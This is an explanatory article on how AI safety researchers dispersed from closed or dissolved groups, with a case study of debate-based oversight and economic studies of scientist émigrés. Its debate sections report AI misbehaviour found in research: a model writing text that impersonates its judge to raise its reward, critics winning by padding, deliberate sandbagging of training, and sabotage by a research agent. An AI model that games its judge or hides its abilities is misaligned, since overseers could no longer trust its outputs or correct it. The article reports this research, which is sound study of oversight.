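# How researchers from closed or shrinking AI safety groups spread their research agendas

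## Research groups, research agendas and the ways a group can end

AI alignment is research on making AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend. Much of it has come from small groups, several of which have closed, shrunk or changed direction since 2020. Many of their members kept working on related problems, and took their questions, methods and contacts to new employers or to organisations they founded. Work that began in an Oxford office or a company team may now continue in a rival company, a charity or a government institute.

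Developers train a modern AI system by rewarding some outputs over others, and nobody can reliably tell from the result what the system has learned to aim at. So a model that behaves well in every test may still behave badly in a situation the tests left out. Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024) described the field's aim in everyday terms as making AI programs share the goals of the people who use them. "Superalignment" usually means the same aim for future systems much more capable than today's.

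Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind employ alignment researchers alongside the engineers who build the models. Universities have housed some of the more philosophical work. The most relevant centres here are two at Oxford, the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) and the Global Priorities Institute (GPI), though alignment was only one of many topics at both. Nonprofits include the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and Timaeus, which uses singular learning theory, a branch of mathematics, to study how neural networks learn. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) does alignment research and helps fund other people's. The fund it runs with partners awarded grants of £50,000 to £1,000,000 in 2025, and can also provide computing time.

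Researchers can do different work in these places. The founders of Resolution, a nonprofit that people from AISI's alignment team and Timaeus set up in 2026, argue that some problems need the close access to the newest models that company staff have, while others suit universities or independent organisations. (Clark (2026), in *Import AI 461*, reported the launch in June under its original name, Sequent.) Pay also differs. Resolution advertises pay well above what nonprofits and universities normally offer, but will not match the equity (a stake in the company) that the leading AI companies give their staff.

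### What makes up a research agenda

A research agenda is a set of open questions together with the methods, assumptions and standards of success that people use to pursue them. Resolution, for example, has built much of its agenda on the question of whether a model that behaves well in tests will also behave well outside them. Its method is to combine mathematical proofs about training procedures with experiments. The proofs assume conditions on the training process that the founders concede real neural networks may not strictly meet. Its demanding standard of success is to have good reasons for confidence before anyone trains a superintelligent system, that is, one far beyond human ability.

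Another team could study the same question by running the model through thousands of test cases and repairing what fails. It would assume that the test cases resemble real use, and count a falling failure rate as success. The two teams would share a topic but have different agendas, because their methods, assumptions and measures of success differ. A result that satisfies one team might not satisfy the other.

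### Four ways for a group to end

A *closure* ends a whole institute, so everyone still there has to leave, including administrators, junior staff and people who would have preferred to stay. At a university the warning can be very long. FHI's researchers worked on temporary contracts, according to Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, and the institute's host, Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, froze hiring and fundraising from 2020. In late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the remaining contracts, and the institute shut on 16 April 2024, according to its closing statement. Staff had only months of formal notice, but anyone who recognised the freeze as a sign of closure had more than three years' warning.

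An institute can close while it still has money. The foundation Open Philanthropy (now called Coefficient Giving) gave FHI £13.3 million in 2018. Sandberg (2024) writes in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* that much of this went unspent because the faculty had little administrative capacity for hiring and later stopped hiring altogether. Grants of this kind pay for posts at a particular institution. GPI also depended on them: Open Philanthropy recommended two grants worth £2,395,000 for GPI's operating costs, which went through Oxford University and a charity, Effective Ventures Foundation. A researcher who leaves such an institute normally has to find a new salary or grant at another institution.

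A *dissolved team* is one that its employer breaks up while the organisation around it continues. Its members can then choose, at least formally, whether to leave the organisation, and the number who do varies widely. Both leaders of OpenAI's Superalignment team, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in the week of May 2024 when the team's end became public. In October 2024 Miles Brundage left the company and announced the end of his team, AGI Readiness, which worked on how prepared OpenAI and the world were for AI of roughly human generality. Fortune (2024) quoted him as saying that its staff would join other teams. It is not clear that anybody left when OpenAI dissolved Mission Alignment, a small team that promoted the company's stated mission. According to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*, the company moved the seven employees to other teams and gave the leader,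 Joshua Achiam, the title of "chief futurist".

Outsiders tend to hear about a dissolved team after the fact. OpenAI told Axios that it had begun to fold Superalignment's work into its research teams "weeks ago". People who stay keep their salaries, but someone must still request computing time for the old agenda. Companies that have broken up safety teams argue that the work does more good spread through the organisation than confined to one team. Critics reply that safety work gets resources and a say in decisions only when it has a dedicated team. Leike's experience weakens the critics' argument, since he led a dedicated team and still complained that it could not get enough computing power. It does little to support the companies' argument either, because a team that was short of resources when it had a name and two senior leaders is unlikely to do better without them.

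People who leave a company have a different money problem. MIRI's newsletter relayed a report by the journalist Kelsey Piper that OpenAI had bound departing staff to an indefinite ban on criticising the company by threatening to take away equity they had already earned. OpenAI's executives later told former employees that they would not enforce the ban. While the threat stood, a former employee with valuable equity could be unable to explain publicly why they had left without risking its loss.

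People can disagree about whether a team has been dissolved. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from the company's models, at the end of July 2026. OpenAI denies it. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, explains that the two sides agree that senior people answer separately for subjects such as biological risk and cybersecurity, and that apparently nobody lost a job. OpenAI adds that these people all report to one head of safety. The two sides disagree about whether that still amounts to a team. A few weeks earlier, OpenAI had put its safety teams under a research executive as the head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, departed. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, counts this as the second such merger in under two years. A new reporting line may matter a good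 deal for an agenda, but it leaves the teams in place, so it does not count as a group ending.

An organisation can also *drop an agenda* and carry on with other things. MIRI's Agent Foundations team, which included Scott Garrabrant, worked on the mathematics of rational agency. The team and the institute parted ways at the end of June 2024. According to MIRI's newsletter, Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had set the team up, had grown increasingly pessimistic that such work would bring significant results in the time available. In terms of the four parts of an agenda, the questions had not changed, but Soares and Yudkowsky no longer held the assumption that there was time to answer them.

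This kind of ending removes the people who work on one agenda and leaves their colleagues in place. Because the employer is dealing with a whole team, the members can in principle leave as a group. MIRI's leaders considered moving the team to other problems or making it an independent group under fiscal sponsorship, in which an existing charity does the paperwork and holds reserved funds for a project with no legal body of its own. They decided against both, and the members left to continue as independent researchers, with complete freedom over their agenda but no employer to fund it. OpenAI said it would continue Superalignment's work in-house, whereas MIRI was not going to pursue agent foundations if the departing members didn't.

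Finally, people can *leave steadily*, without any announcement that the group has ended. Each person picks a date and arranges the next job, and those with the best offers probably go first. Fortune reported that about half of OpenAI's safety-focused staff had left by August 2024, before the AGI Readiness team disbanded. The same thing happened over a longer period at FHI, where Sandberg writes that the institute lost its lead researchers and, above all, its junior ones because of the freeze. OpenAI and FHI therefore each belong under two headings. Much of FHI's dispersal happened before it closed in April 2024, so anyone who dates the dispersal to the closure will look for its effects in the wrong years.

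Some of these departures are involuntary. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company wrote on X that they had broken its rules on sensitive information, and the researchers accused it of putting corporate interests before safety. Dismissed researchers don't choose when they leave, and a dispute over confidential material may limit what they can use elsewhere.

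### Alumni diasporas and spinouts

An *alumni diaspora* is the former members of one group, considered together after they have moved to several other places. Ordinary staff turnover looks similar to the person leaving, but the group hires a successor and the agenda stays where it was. Turnover at the Global Priorities Institute was planned while it was running. Its training programme for young economists sent them on to Berkeley, Stanford, Chicago, Oxford and Zurich, among others, according to the institute's closing page. Since the institute closed in July 2025, these people have been part of a diaspora, and progress on some of its questions now depends on whether they and others choose to pick them up. A hiring freeze has a similar but slower effect, because the group does not replace people who leave.

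A single resignation does not create a diaspora, even if it gets a lot of attention. When Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 over the risk of human extinction, *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) described a surge of public concern about AI, but Anthropic's research groups remained. *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) covered a cluster of resignations from OpenAI and Anthropic in February 2026. These people quit in the same week, but that does not mean they shared a research agenda.

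The groups' alumni also overlap. According to Ough, Leike spent time at FHI, then led alignment work at OpenAI, and is now at Anthropic. An idea he brings to Anthropic could come from either of those earlier groups or from neither.

Some researchers who leave form a *spinout*, which is either a new organisation founded by people from a parent organisation or a team that becomes independent of it. FHI's largest team became independent in 2021 to escape the faculty's restrictions, becoming the Centre for the Governance of AI. Anthropic was founded by people who left OpenAI, which announced that Dario Amodei, its vice president of research, and "a handful" of colleagues were leaving to plan a new project (OpenAI, 2020). Resolution has two parent organisations. By contrast, the Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI) is a new nonprofit whose founders made their names in cryptography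 and other fields. Its agenda resembles Resolution's in seeking guarantees under explicit assumptions. Organisations can evidently arrive at similar standards of success without one inheriting them from the other, so similarity alone doesn't show that one agenda came from another.

The main events, in order of date:

| Date | Group | Kind of event | What happened to the people | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
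| December 2020 to early 2021 | OpenAI researchers | People leave, many with a joint plan | Amodei and colleagues start what becomes Anthropic | OpenAI |
| April 2024 | Future of Humanity Institute | Closure | Remaining contracts end; many had left earlier | Sandberg |
| May 2024 | OpenAI, Superalignment | Dissolved team | Both leaders leave; research teams take over the work | Axios |
| June 2024 | MIRI, Agent Foundations | Agenda dropped | The team leaves to work independently | MIRI |
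| October 2024 | OpenAI, AGI Readiness | Dissolved team | The leader leaves; staff join other teams | Fortune |
| July 2025 | Global Priorities Institute | Closure | The institute ends; its agendas stay online | Global Priorities Institute |
| Early 2026 | OpenAI, Mission Alignment | Dissolved team | Seven employees move to other teams | Platformer |
| July 2026 | OpenAI, Preparedness | Dissolved team (OpenAI disputes this) | Senior staff divide the subjects between them | Constantin |

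Suppose five people leave a group in the same month. If each learns new methods from new colleagues, the field may end up with more approaches than it had. If all five carry on exactly as before, the field has one approach pursued in five places, which someone looking at a map of organisations could mistake for variety. In either case, the five may stop reading one another's drafts.

The founders of Resolution stayed out of the AI companies partly because they think safety research there has narrowed to too few approaches, most of them purely empirical. They combined two groups partly because organisations that share ideas only every six months would get very few exchanges before superintelligence arrives, if it arrives within a few years. They were hiring and raising money when they wrote this, so they were also promoting their organisation. Still, their concerns are a useful basis for comparing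 the events in the table, by asking whether each one increased the number of approaches to alignment, copied one approach into several places, or broke the links between people who used to check each other's work.

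## What a researcher takes along and what stays behind: the case of AI safety via debate

AI safety via debate is a method for supervising AI systems on questions too hard for their supervisors to answer alone. Two systems argue, and a weaker judge, who may be a person or a smaller model, decides which won. Geoffrey Irving has worked on it at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, AISI and now Resolution. He and his colleagues published on debate at each of the first three, and their papers provide a fairly good record of what he took along and what he left behind.

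Questions, proofs and published methods spread most easily, even when nobody changes jobs, because a stranger can read a proof and continue from it. Unwritten skill spreads only through people who have it. The founders of Resolution suggest that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics, and that people learn this kind of judgement through long experience and close mentoring. Researchers can also keep their contacts when they move. Two DeepMind researchers kept writing with Irving after he left for the government. A reputation with funders can survive a move too. Irving announced a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving when Resolution was at most a few months old.

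Computing power, unreleased models and company code usually stay behind. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) describes debate experiments at DeepMind that used a private training algorithm and a private set of mathematics problems. A former employee could try the same idea with other materials but could not rerun the experiment. Confidential results also stay behind, and outsiders rarely learn that they exist. Irving mentioned in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Preparing for Debate AI with Geoffrey Irving* (2022), that his DeepMind team had done parts of the work on longer debates but had not shared it. Most colleagues stay too, although Jacob Pfau and Alex Holness-Tofts of AISI's alignment team joined Irving in founding Resolution.

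*Carriage* is the continuation of an agenda at a new place because a person who worked on it moved there. To count as carriage, a case should meet three conditions:

1. The agenda appears at the new place after the move.
2. It would probably not have appeared there otherwise.
3. It keeps its questions and its standards of success.

Methods and assumptions may change, because researchers are supposed to improve them. The condition about what would have happened without the new hire is the hardest to check, because nobody can observe it. The best available evidence is usually what the employer was doing before the person arrived and whether similar groups took up the agenda without such a hire.

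### How debate works

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, started from a limit of human feedback. People can reward a model for a good answer only if they can recognise one. The three authors, then all at OpenAI, proposed to train models on a game instead:

1. Two AI debaters, usually called Alice and Bob, see a question, and each gives an answer.
2. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
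3. A human judge reads the exchange and picks the debater who gave the most true and useful information.
4. The game is zero-sum, so whatever one debater gains the other loses.

Training strengthens whatever wins, so the proposal depends on the central claim of "AI safety via debate", that in this game it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. The paper's example is a question about where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge never sees a full comparison of the two places. Each debater has a reason to choose the strongest objection available, so the judge only has to settle the last point in dispute.

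To find out how hard a question such a judge could settle in principle, Irving and his co-authors replaced the human with an algorithm and used complexity theory, which sorts problems by the time or memory a computer needs to solve them. An algorithm runs in *polynomial time* if its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of the question, such as the square or the cube. Exponential growth, such as doubling with every added symbol, is much faster.

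A polynomial-time judge alone can answer the questions in the class P. If one debater, Alice, may give the judge a proposed solution to check, the judge can answer the questions in NP. If a second debater, Bob, may then reply, Alice wins if she has a statement $x$ that the judge accepts whatever reply $y$ Bob gives. This is written $\exists x\,\forall y\; H(q,x,y)$, where $q$ is the question and $H$ is the judge. Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for all". If the number of turns may grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate covers all of PSPACE, the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. The proof is short because, by a textbook theorem, every PSPACE problem can be written in this alternating form. The proof assumes optimal play, in which both debaters always make the best possible move.

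"AI safety via debate" illustrates this with the question of how many primes lie below $2^{100}$, a number with 31 digits. Alice states the total and the count for the lower half of the range, which also fixes the count for the upper half. If her total is wrong, at least one of the halves must be wrong, and Bob names it. Alice then splits that half in the same way, and they repeat this until, after a hundred halvings, one number is left and the judge checks whether it is prime. The judge only has to do some subtraction and a single test, and Alice's best strategy is to give the right total at the start.

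However, Bob can name the wrong half only if he knows the right counts, and the fastest known way to compute them takes exponential time. The theorem therefore assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power. No real AI system has that, and much of the later theory is an attempt to do without this assumption.

The 2018 experiment was much simpler. Two programs were given a picture of a handwritten digit, and each claimed it was a different digit, one honestly and one falsely. They took turns revealing pixels to an image classifier that received no other input. With six random pixels, the classifier identified the right digit 59.4% of the time. With six pixels chosen by the programs, the honest one won 88.9% of the time. The programs could not misreport a pixel, so the experiment tested selective evidence but not false evidence.

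### Human debates at OpenAI

Irving hired Beth Barnes at OpenAI to find out whether debate worked with people. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes the team's work in the second half of 2019. Human debaters argued over physics puzzles, such as whether the water level changes when a floating ice cube containing an air bubble melts. One debater defended the right answer and the other a worse one, and the judge did not know the subject.

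Free-form debates did not work reliably, even with clever judges who spent about an hour on them. Dishonest debaters dodged questions, or said afterwards that they had meant something else. The team responded with rules for splitting an argument into claims and pursuing one at a time. They also added cross-examination, in which a debater questions copies of the opponent that cannot talk to each other. An evasive opponent is then likely to give inconsistent answers.

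Then they reached a problem they could not fix. A dishonest debater could present an argument so large that neither side could find its flaw, and under the rules an argument that nobody refutes stands. Researchers now call this the *obfuscated arguments problem*. In the prime-counting example, Bob is fairly sure that Alice's total is wrong but can't tell which half to attack.

The team also changed its standard of success. It had planned to compare judges who read a debate with judges who did not, but it switched to a fixed target, which was for judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time within ten minutes. A small improvement over a baseline would not have shown that honest debaters had the systematic advantage that training requires.

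### DeepMind: an honest debater with limited computing power

Irving led the Scalable Alignment Team at DeepMind. He told AXRP in 2022 that debate was still the agenda, or part of a larger one, and that he was building up to it. He counted GopherCite, a language model that supports its claims with quotations, among the preparatory projects. Debates have to end on facts that a judge can check, and quotations provide more of those facts.

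That is his own description, and a company with no interest in debate would also want a model that cites its sources. The evidence that he took the debate agenda with him becomes much stronger in November 2023, when *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) addressed the assumption of unlimited computing power.

They considered a long computation in which some steps need human judgement, such as drafting a contract in which every clause must be acceptable. In their protocols, the honest debater can always win with a polynomial number of steps, even if the dishonest one has unlimited computing power. In the simplest setting, the honest debater needs on the order of $T \log T$ steps for a computation of $T$ steps. The number of questions a human must answer doesn't grow with the length of the computation, so a person might read a few sentences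 of the contract instead of all of it.

The paper also fixed a smaller problem. The 2018 method for checking a long simulation worked only if the simulation contained no randomness, while the 2023 protocols allow for human judgements that vary from one occasion to the next. However, the protocols require the debaters to be able to write out the whole argument in a form that people could check in full, given enough time.

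This work clearly passes two parts of the test. It appeared after the move, and it kept both the question (how can a weak judge supervise a strong system?) and the standard (a proof that the honest side wins). It is less certain whether DeepMind would have worked on debate anyway. The 2018 paper was public, and a company that builds large models has its own reasons to want better supervision. But Irving led the team and co-wrote the paper, and he said he had carried the work forward from OpenAI.

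### AISI: arguments too large to check

Irving left DeepMind in December 2023 and started at AISI in April 2024. He did not expect to take debate with him. In *Reflections on AISI*, he recalls thinking that he was setting aside technical safety research to advise on policy. AISI does not seem to have been planning such work either. Irving writes in *Why I joined AISI* that most of its technical work at the time was testing models for dangerous capabilities and testing their safeguards. When he asked what he would work on, somebody asked him what he thought, and he filled a whiteboard with topics. Because AISI left the list to him, it probably would not have produced the same research without him, which makes it the clearest case in Irving's career of a research agenda moving with him.

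*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) returns to the problem that had stopped the OpenAI team and changes Bob's role. Alice, the prover, still breaks her claim into smaller ones. Bob, the estimator, no longer has to find the flaw and only estimates the probability that each smaller claim is true. Alice must then pick one of his estimates and argue that it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim.

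Suppose Alice has written a program with a bug that neither she nor Bob can find. In the older game Bob would lose, because he can't point to the bug. In the newer game he can give low probabilities to the parts that look doubtful, and Alice can't show that any particular number is wrong. If her program is sound, she can offer enough tests to make low probabilities look unreasonable. Brown-Cohen and co-authors prove that an honest estimator can win on average with about as much computation as the opponent uses.

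Under this protocol, Alice can lose even when she is honest and her argument is correct. This can happen when a small change in the probability of one part of the argument would overturn its conclusion. The guarantee for honest provers therefore requires a *stable* argument, one that such changes do not overturn. The protocol errs on the side of rejecting true claims, which is safer than accepting false ones, but it would be of little use if most of the important arguments turned out to be unstable.

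The original main theorem was wrong because of the paper's definition of stability. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, who work at universities in California and Texas, found and fixed the error, and the July 2026 version lists them as co-authors. They needed no unreleased model or company code. Researchers can evidently start contributing to a proof without anyone changing employer. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) is another example. It names the 2023 work on doubly-efficient debate as the most closely related and looks for protocols that keep the efficiency with only one prover.

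AISI's other contribution suits a government body. A theorem about a game does not tell anyone whether a company may safely use a particular system. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, set out what would have to be true in between. A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a stated setting. Theirs concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it. It rests on four claims:

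- Training has made the agent good at the debate game.
- Being good at the game implies that the agent is honest in nearly all cases.
- Continued training keeps it honest while it is in use.
- The setting is one in which a few errors cannot do serious harm.

Each claim has gaps. The first fails if models deliberately avoid a winning strategy so that training will not reinforce it, and the authors do not yet know how to rule this out. The second needs a protocol that defeats obfuscated arguments, and for this they relied on the prover-estimator work, which was unpublished at the time. They must also assume that human judgements are good enough on the questions that reach a person. They do not think anyone could make a strong case along these lines today.

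Irving told 80,000 Hours in 2026 that obfuscated arguments still had no good solution, and that the problem affects every method in which models help to supervise themselves. At Resolution, debate is part of one of several research areas. Its founders also ask whether practical training can reach the honest strategies that the theorems show to be optimal, a question the earlier papers mostly left open.

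### Three authors, three destinations

"AI safety via debate" (2018) had three authors, who later worked at three different organisations. Geoffrey Irving went to DeepMind, Paul Christiano founded his own research organisation, and Dario Amodei went on to lead Anthropic. If moving were enough to carry an agenda, all three organisations should have continued the work on debate.

Christiano kept working on debate for a while, taking part in the human experiments at OpenAI and writing with Barnes about the obstacles they had found. He later turned to *eliciting latent knowledge*, the problem of getting a model to report what it knows. Irving told AXRP that this problem concerns whether a model will explain itself honestly at all, whereas debate assumes that it will roughly play the explaining game and tries to make the game as powerful as possible. Irving thinks a full solution needs both, but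 Christiano had moved to a different question, so his move does not count as taking debate along.

Amodei may never have relied on debate as much as Irving did. Irving told 80,000 Hours that the two were already disagreeing at a blackboard in 2018 or 2019. Amodei expected a model trained on plenty of good behaviour to keep behaving well as it grew more capable, while Irving expected something to change once models passed human level, where none of the training data would apply. People who expect good behaviour to carry over by itself have less need for debate, a game that lets weak judges supervise strong systems.

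Debate reached Anthropic in some form. In the talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, the researcher Sam Bowman presented a research agenda on debate between AI systems that he had developed with a collaborator at Anthropic. He called it a fork of a longer series of ideas, and named the 2018 paper and later work by Irving, Barnes and others. Anyone could have read those publications, so the talk is poor evidence that Amodei brought debate with him. He may still have done so, since a chief executive can support an agenda without writing any of the papers.

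### The copy that stayed at DeepMind

DeepMind kept publishing on debate after Irving left. In July 2024, Zachary Kenton, Noah Siegel and others there published *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. They compared debate with *consultancy*, in which a single system argues for an answer and the judge asks it questions. Debate did better, though they noted that consultancy is probably easy to beat when the consultant has to defend a wrong answer half the time. The paper came out seven months after Irving left, so some of the work may have begun while he was there.

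That explanation doesn't account for the work Kenton and colleagues reported in August 2026. They trained a model through debate to study *reward hacking*, in which a model learns to exploit its judge's mistakes instead of doing the task. Their model, of the same class as Gemini 2.5 Flash, solved competition-style mathematics problems while a weaker Gemini model judged the answers. In the comparison runs, the judge saw only the solution. In the debate runs, the same model also played a critic, which received a higher reward when the judge had less confidence in the solution.

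Without a critic, the model soon learned to write passages impersonating the judge. Almost a third of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained such passages, and its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% with a critic, 72.6% without one, and 77.3% for a model trained on the true answers. The two-point gain is small, but accuracy also stayed near its peak with a critic, which is more useful because nobody could tell when to stop training on questions without known answers.

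Some results in the same paper should worry supporters of debate. In early runs with no limit on length, critics won almost every time by writing more, so the researchers capped them at 150 words. They think critics will learn to fool the judge unless somebody restricts them. When they rewarded a critic for convincing the judge of the truth, whichever side that favoured, it improved only slowly. If telling the truth were a natural advantage with this judge, the critic should have learned faster.

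So work on debate continued at DeepMind after Irving took the agenda with him, and the two lines of work have specialised. Training experiments, which need a company's models and computing power, continue at DeepMind, while much of the theory has come from AISI and the universities. Irving admits in *Reflections on AISI* that he used to underrate how much independent groups could do. Jonah Brown-Cohen, who has stayed at DeepMind, co-wrote both the prover-estimator paper and the 2026 training paper, so the two lines of work still share at least one researcher.

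### Experiments by other groups

Publications have also carried debate to people who list no affiliation with any of Irving's employers. Their work helps show what would have happened if Irving had not moved. The idea can spread without a researcher changing jobs, which makes it somewhat harder to establish that he brought it to DeepMind.

The earlier experiments gave mixed results. In 2022, short debates did not help judges answer reading-comprehension questions. Studies in 2023 and 2024 found a benefit when the debaters could see a text hidden from the judge, but this may only mean that debaters are good at finding quotations. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) removed the debaters' advantage by letting the judge see the whole problem. They tested five pairs of stronger and weaker models on programming problems and visual logic puzzles.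 A critic made no difference in two pairs, but in the other three it improved the judge's verdicts by 7 to 16 points over consultancy, on a score that weighs right and wrong answers equally. The critic helped where it was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers, and where the judge checked its claims instead of just summarising them, though five pairs are too few to establish this as a rule.

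Elasky and his co-authors also found that dropping the later rounds made no measurable difference, and that a single critique gave most of the benefit. Kenton and colleagues saw no gain from an extra round, except when they deliberately weakened the judge. Irving said in 2026 that current models lose accuracy after a few turns of argument. The theorems rely on long debates that narrow to one small claim, so experiments with one or two rounds provide little evidence about them.

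Human judges raise other problems. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, asked 369 people to read AI-written debates about detective stories and name the culprit. In most of the debates, one side used a rhetorical trick, such as needless jargon, padding or a logical fallacy. The tricks moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether or not that side was right. The researchers used only tricks that had changed at least one AI judge's verdict, so ordinary rhetoric may have less effect. They also never let both sides use tricks in the same debate, though two debaters in training probably would.

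*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports more encouraging results for people. In its experiments, 507 participants judged questions on little-known topics in science and technology, and about half of them started with a false general belief about their topic. Among those who judged a debate alone, the share with the right answer rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Among those who questioned a single consultant, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%. The debate group started below the 50% expected from guessing, so part of its rise may come from people who guessed wrongly and then guessed again. Results for AI judges were inconsistent. With no beliefs planted in advance, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90% after reading debates, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance.

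Human judges did best, at 65.3%, when several judges' votes were combined and weighted by confidence. Carro and her co-authors count an improvement over people's earlier beliefs as support for debate. The OpenAI team of 2019 had dropped that kind of comparison in favour of its 90% target. The result would have fallen short for the team that Irving left, though the percentages are not strictly comparable because the two groups used different questions and rules.

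## Evidence from earlier dispersals of scientists and engineers

Nobody can know for certain what AISI would have studied if Irving had not joined it. Economists who study the spread of knowledge have the same difficulty, because people choose whether, when, and where to move. If Chicago chemists start citing a colleague's work after she moves there, she may have brought them ideas they would otherwise have missed, but she may also have picked Chicago because they were already interested.

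People who move also tend to differ from people who stay. For a draft of *Immigration & Ideas*, Ganguli (2012) collected Soviet scientists' papers from the 1980s. Averaged over these papers, authors who later emigrated to the United States had 783 citations, against 327 for those who did not. If we compared the two groups directly, we would attribute to emigration a gap that existed before anyone left.

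Some studies use historical events that forced or allowed scientists to move for reasons unrelated to the promise of their research, such as the Nazi government's dismissal of Jewish scientists in 1933 and the unexpected opening of the Soviet borders around 1990. Others use the early deaths of eminent scientists. Such events make it easier to find a comparison group that resembles the people affected, but they don't remove choice altogether, since a dismissed chemist still had to find a country that would take him.

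### Newcomers and the people already in a field

A German law of April 1933 forced Jewish civil servants out of their posts, and most professors were civil servants. *German Jewish Émigrés and U.S. Invention* (Moser, Voena and Waldinger, 2013) covers all 535 chemistry professors and lecturers at German and Austrian universities. Ninety-three lost their posts by 1941, and 26 of those went on to work in the United States. The paper compares the 60 US patent classes in which at least one of these 26 émigrés had patented with the 106 classes in which only the other chemists had.

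Moser and colleagues counted only patents by American inventors, excluding the émigrés' own. In the émigré classes, patents by Americans rose from 149.3 per class a year before 1933 to 287.3 afterwards, a gain of 138. In the comparison classes, they rose from 218.4 to 248.6, a gain of about 30. If the émigré classes would otherwise have grown by the same amount, the arrivals account for the remaining gain of roughly 108 patents. This method is called *difference in differences*. After adjusting for factors such as the age of each class, Moser and colleagues put the effect at 75.4 patents, or 31% of the average in the comparison classes.

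But the émigrés may have gone into classes that were about to grow anyway. Their classes were about four years younger than the rest, and young technologies often grow faster. Moser and colleagues therefore used an *instrumental variable*, which is something that influenced which classes the émigrés worked in but should not have affected American patenting in any other way. They chose the classes in which dismissed chemists had patented before 1933, wherever those chemists later went, because the chemists had not picked these subjects with an American career in mind.

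Such classes were about 34 percentage points more likely than others to become émigré classes, and Americans produced 57.8 more patents a year in them. If the émigrés caused all of that increase, the effect of a class becoming an émigré class is

$$\frac{57.8}{0.339} \approx 170 \text{ patents a year,}$$

or 71% of the comparison average. One possible reason why this is higher than 31% is that anti-Semitic employers kept émigrés out of the most promising fields, so a simple comparison understates what they did. The chemical company Du Pont, for instance, turned down the biochemist Carl Neuberg because he "looked" too Jewish.

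The main weakness is that the result depends on assumptions about how the classes would have grown without the émigrés. When Moser and colleagues let each class continue along its own earlier trend, many of the estimates for single years were no longer distinguishable from zero, and the estimate based on dismissed chemists' fields was lower. Only 13 of the 26 émigrés had any American patents, so the study identified émigré fields from a small number of people. The study gives good reason to believe the effect was positive, but much less reason to trust either percentage.

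The extra patents came mostly from inventors new to the émigrés' fields. Americans who had already patented in those fields became, if anything, slightly less likely to patent again, but about 35% more inventors entered them than the comparison would predict. Three quarters of the additional entrants had never patented in any of the 166 classes. The process was slow, with the gap between the two sets of classes widest in the 1950s and early 1960s, when the émigrés were near retirement.

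The émigrés' research seems to have spread partly through their collaborators. The 47 people who patented jointly with an émigré had 8 patents among them before 1933 and 568 afterwards. Most of the later patents were in the émigrés' fields and had no émigré co-inventor. People who chose to work with an émigré were probably interested in the subject already, so some of them might have entered the field anyway.

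American mathematicians had a much worse experience when Soviet colleagues arrived. More than 1,000 mathematicians left the former Soviet Union after 1992, and around a third eventually settled in the United States. Decades of censorship and restricted travel had led the two countries to specialise in different fields. In the late 1980s, Soviet mathematicians published 1.4 papers on integral equations for every American one, but only 0.06 in statistics. Americans who worked on integral equations therefore faced many new competitors, while statisticians faced almost none.

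In *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians* (2012), Borjas and Doran compared American mathematicians by how closely their earlier work overlapped with Soviet specialities. Those with the most overlap became less productive and less likely to write an outstanding paper, and the weaker mathematicians among them more often moved to lower-ranked institutions or stopped publishing. The Soviet émigrés' students did better than other students at the same institutions, but students of American advisers in Soviet-style fields lost more than the émigrés' students gained. The émigrés' papers roughly made up for the lost American ones, and Borjas and Doran found no evidence that total output grew much.

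In a second study, *Cognitive Mobility*, Borjas and Doran (2015) asked whether mathematicians changed fields. Americans moved out of the fields that the émigrés entered, and new mathematicians avoided those fields for two decades. The émigrés mostly kept to their specialities. Soviet-style fields accounted for 47% of their papers before 1992 and 41% of the papers they published in the 1990s after moving.

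Borjas and Doran describe the opposing forces with a simple model. The change in the productivity of somebody in a Soviet-style field, relative to somebody in an American-style one, is

$$\left(\nu - \frac{1}{\sigma}\right)(m_S - m_A).$$

Here $m_S$ and $m_A$ are the percentage growth in the number of mathematicians in each kind of field. $\nu$ measures how much a larger stock of ideas helps people in that field, and $\sigma$ measures how easily work in one field can replace work in another. If $\nu$ is larger than $1/\sigma$, newcomers help others in their field more than they compete with them. Changing fields has drawbacks, so people should leave only if the net harm from newcomers outweighs those drawbacks. The Americans did leave, so Borjas and Doran conclude that the harm from competition was greater than the benefit of new ideas.

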